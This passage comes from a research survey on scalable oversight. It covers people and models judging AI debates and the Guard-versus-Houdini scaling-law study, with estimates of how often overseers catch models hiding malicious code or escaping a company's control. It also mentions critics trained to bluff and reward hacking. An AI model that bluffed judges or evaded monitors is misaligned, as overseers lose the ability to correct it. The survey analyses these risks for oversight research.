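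This suggests that a developer who only wants accurate labels can ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. The finding may not carry over to training, because training can teach a critic to bluff. Kenton's weakened judge faced such a critic and benefited from a reply to it. The critics in Elasky's study had no such training and seldom invented flaws.

### People judging debates

Models can fail to use a critique, so it matters whether people do better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. The subjects included mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person chose between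 the two statements before and after reading one debate.

The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, the share did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%). Combining several people's votes, weighted differently by judge, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges remained unreliable, at 57.6% compared with the 50% that guessing would give. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval around 57.6% at about 47% to 68%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

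Model judges started with more knowledge, and their accuracy improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Unlike in Elasky's design, each debater had to defend whatever statement it received, so one side always argued for something false. A persuasive case for that side could reduce accuracy more among judges who already knew the answer.

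### Estimating oversight across a capability gap

A developer planning to supervise a much stronger model would like to know in advance how likely the supervision is to succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, called Houdini. Each model has one Elo rating for its skill as Guard and another for its skill as Houdini. The chance that the Guard wins follows the Bradley–Terry model, rescaled to chess ratings:

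P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in the game. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill in the game to general ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They assume that skill stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays about as well as the game allows. The slopes of the Guard's line and its opponent's line determine which side gains more as models improve. In debate, where the Guard is the judge, better models were better judges but mostly no better at misleading a judge. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden function that worked.

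A developer might also supervise in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If both slopes are 1 and the stages are equally spaced, the chance of success with n stages is

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

Here G is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is the gap between their ratings in the game. The table gives two examples with G = 400.

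| Game | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the Guard by 400 points at equal ability (D = 0) | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| Favors neither side at equal ability (D = 400) | 9% | 6% | 3% |

Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages, each of which can fail. Staging helps in the first game because the Guard usually wins against a model only slightly stronger than itself. In the second game the Guard never has an advantage, so extra stages only increase the risk of failure.

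Engels and colleagues use the slopes from their experiments and the best number of stages to estimate success at a gap of 400 points. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for hidden functions in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company's control. A judge who picks a side in a debate at random would succeed half the time, so their model predicts that debate adds almost nothing to guessing at this gap.

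These estimates extend well beyond the data. The models in the experiments had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The debate results also come from only 20 questions per dataset. Engels and colleagues assume that the straight lines continue, that no skill plateaus, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. The last assumption would fail if an early Guard missed a hidden flaw that later models inherited.

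Chatbot Arena ratings are a further weakness, because they reflect what visitors prefer and only partly measure ability. The Houdinis also followed instructions to deceive and were not trained against the Guard they faced. Kenton's judge became less accurate during training although neither its general ability nor its instructions changed, so a single rating can't describe it throughout. Other results suggest that the gap in general ability is too crude a measure. In Wang's experiments, a judge's skill at the task predicted reward hacking better than the gap between judge and policy did, and debate helped Gemini 3 Flash across a wide gap but did not help gpt-oss-20B across a narrow one.
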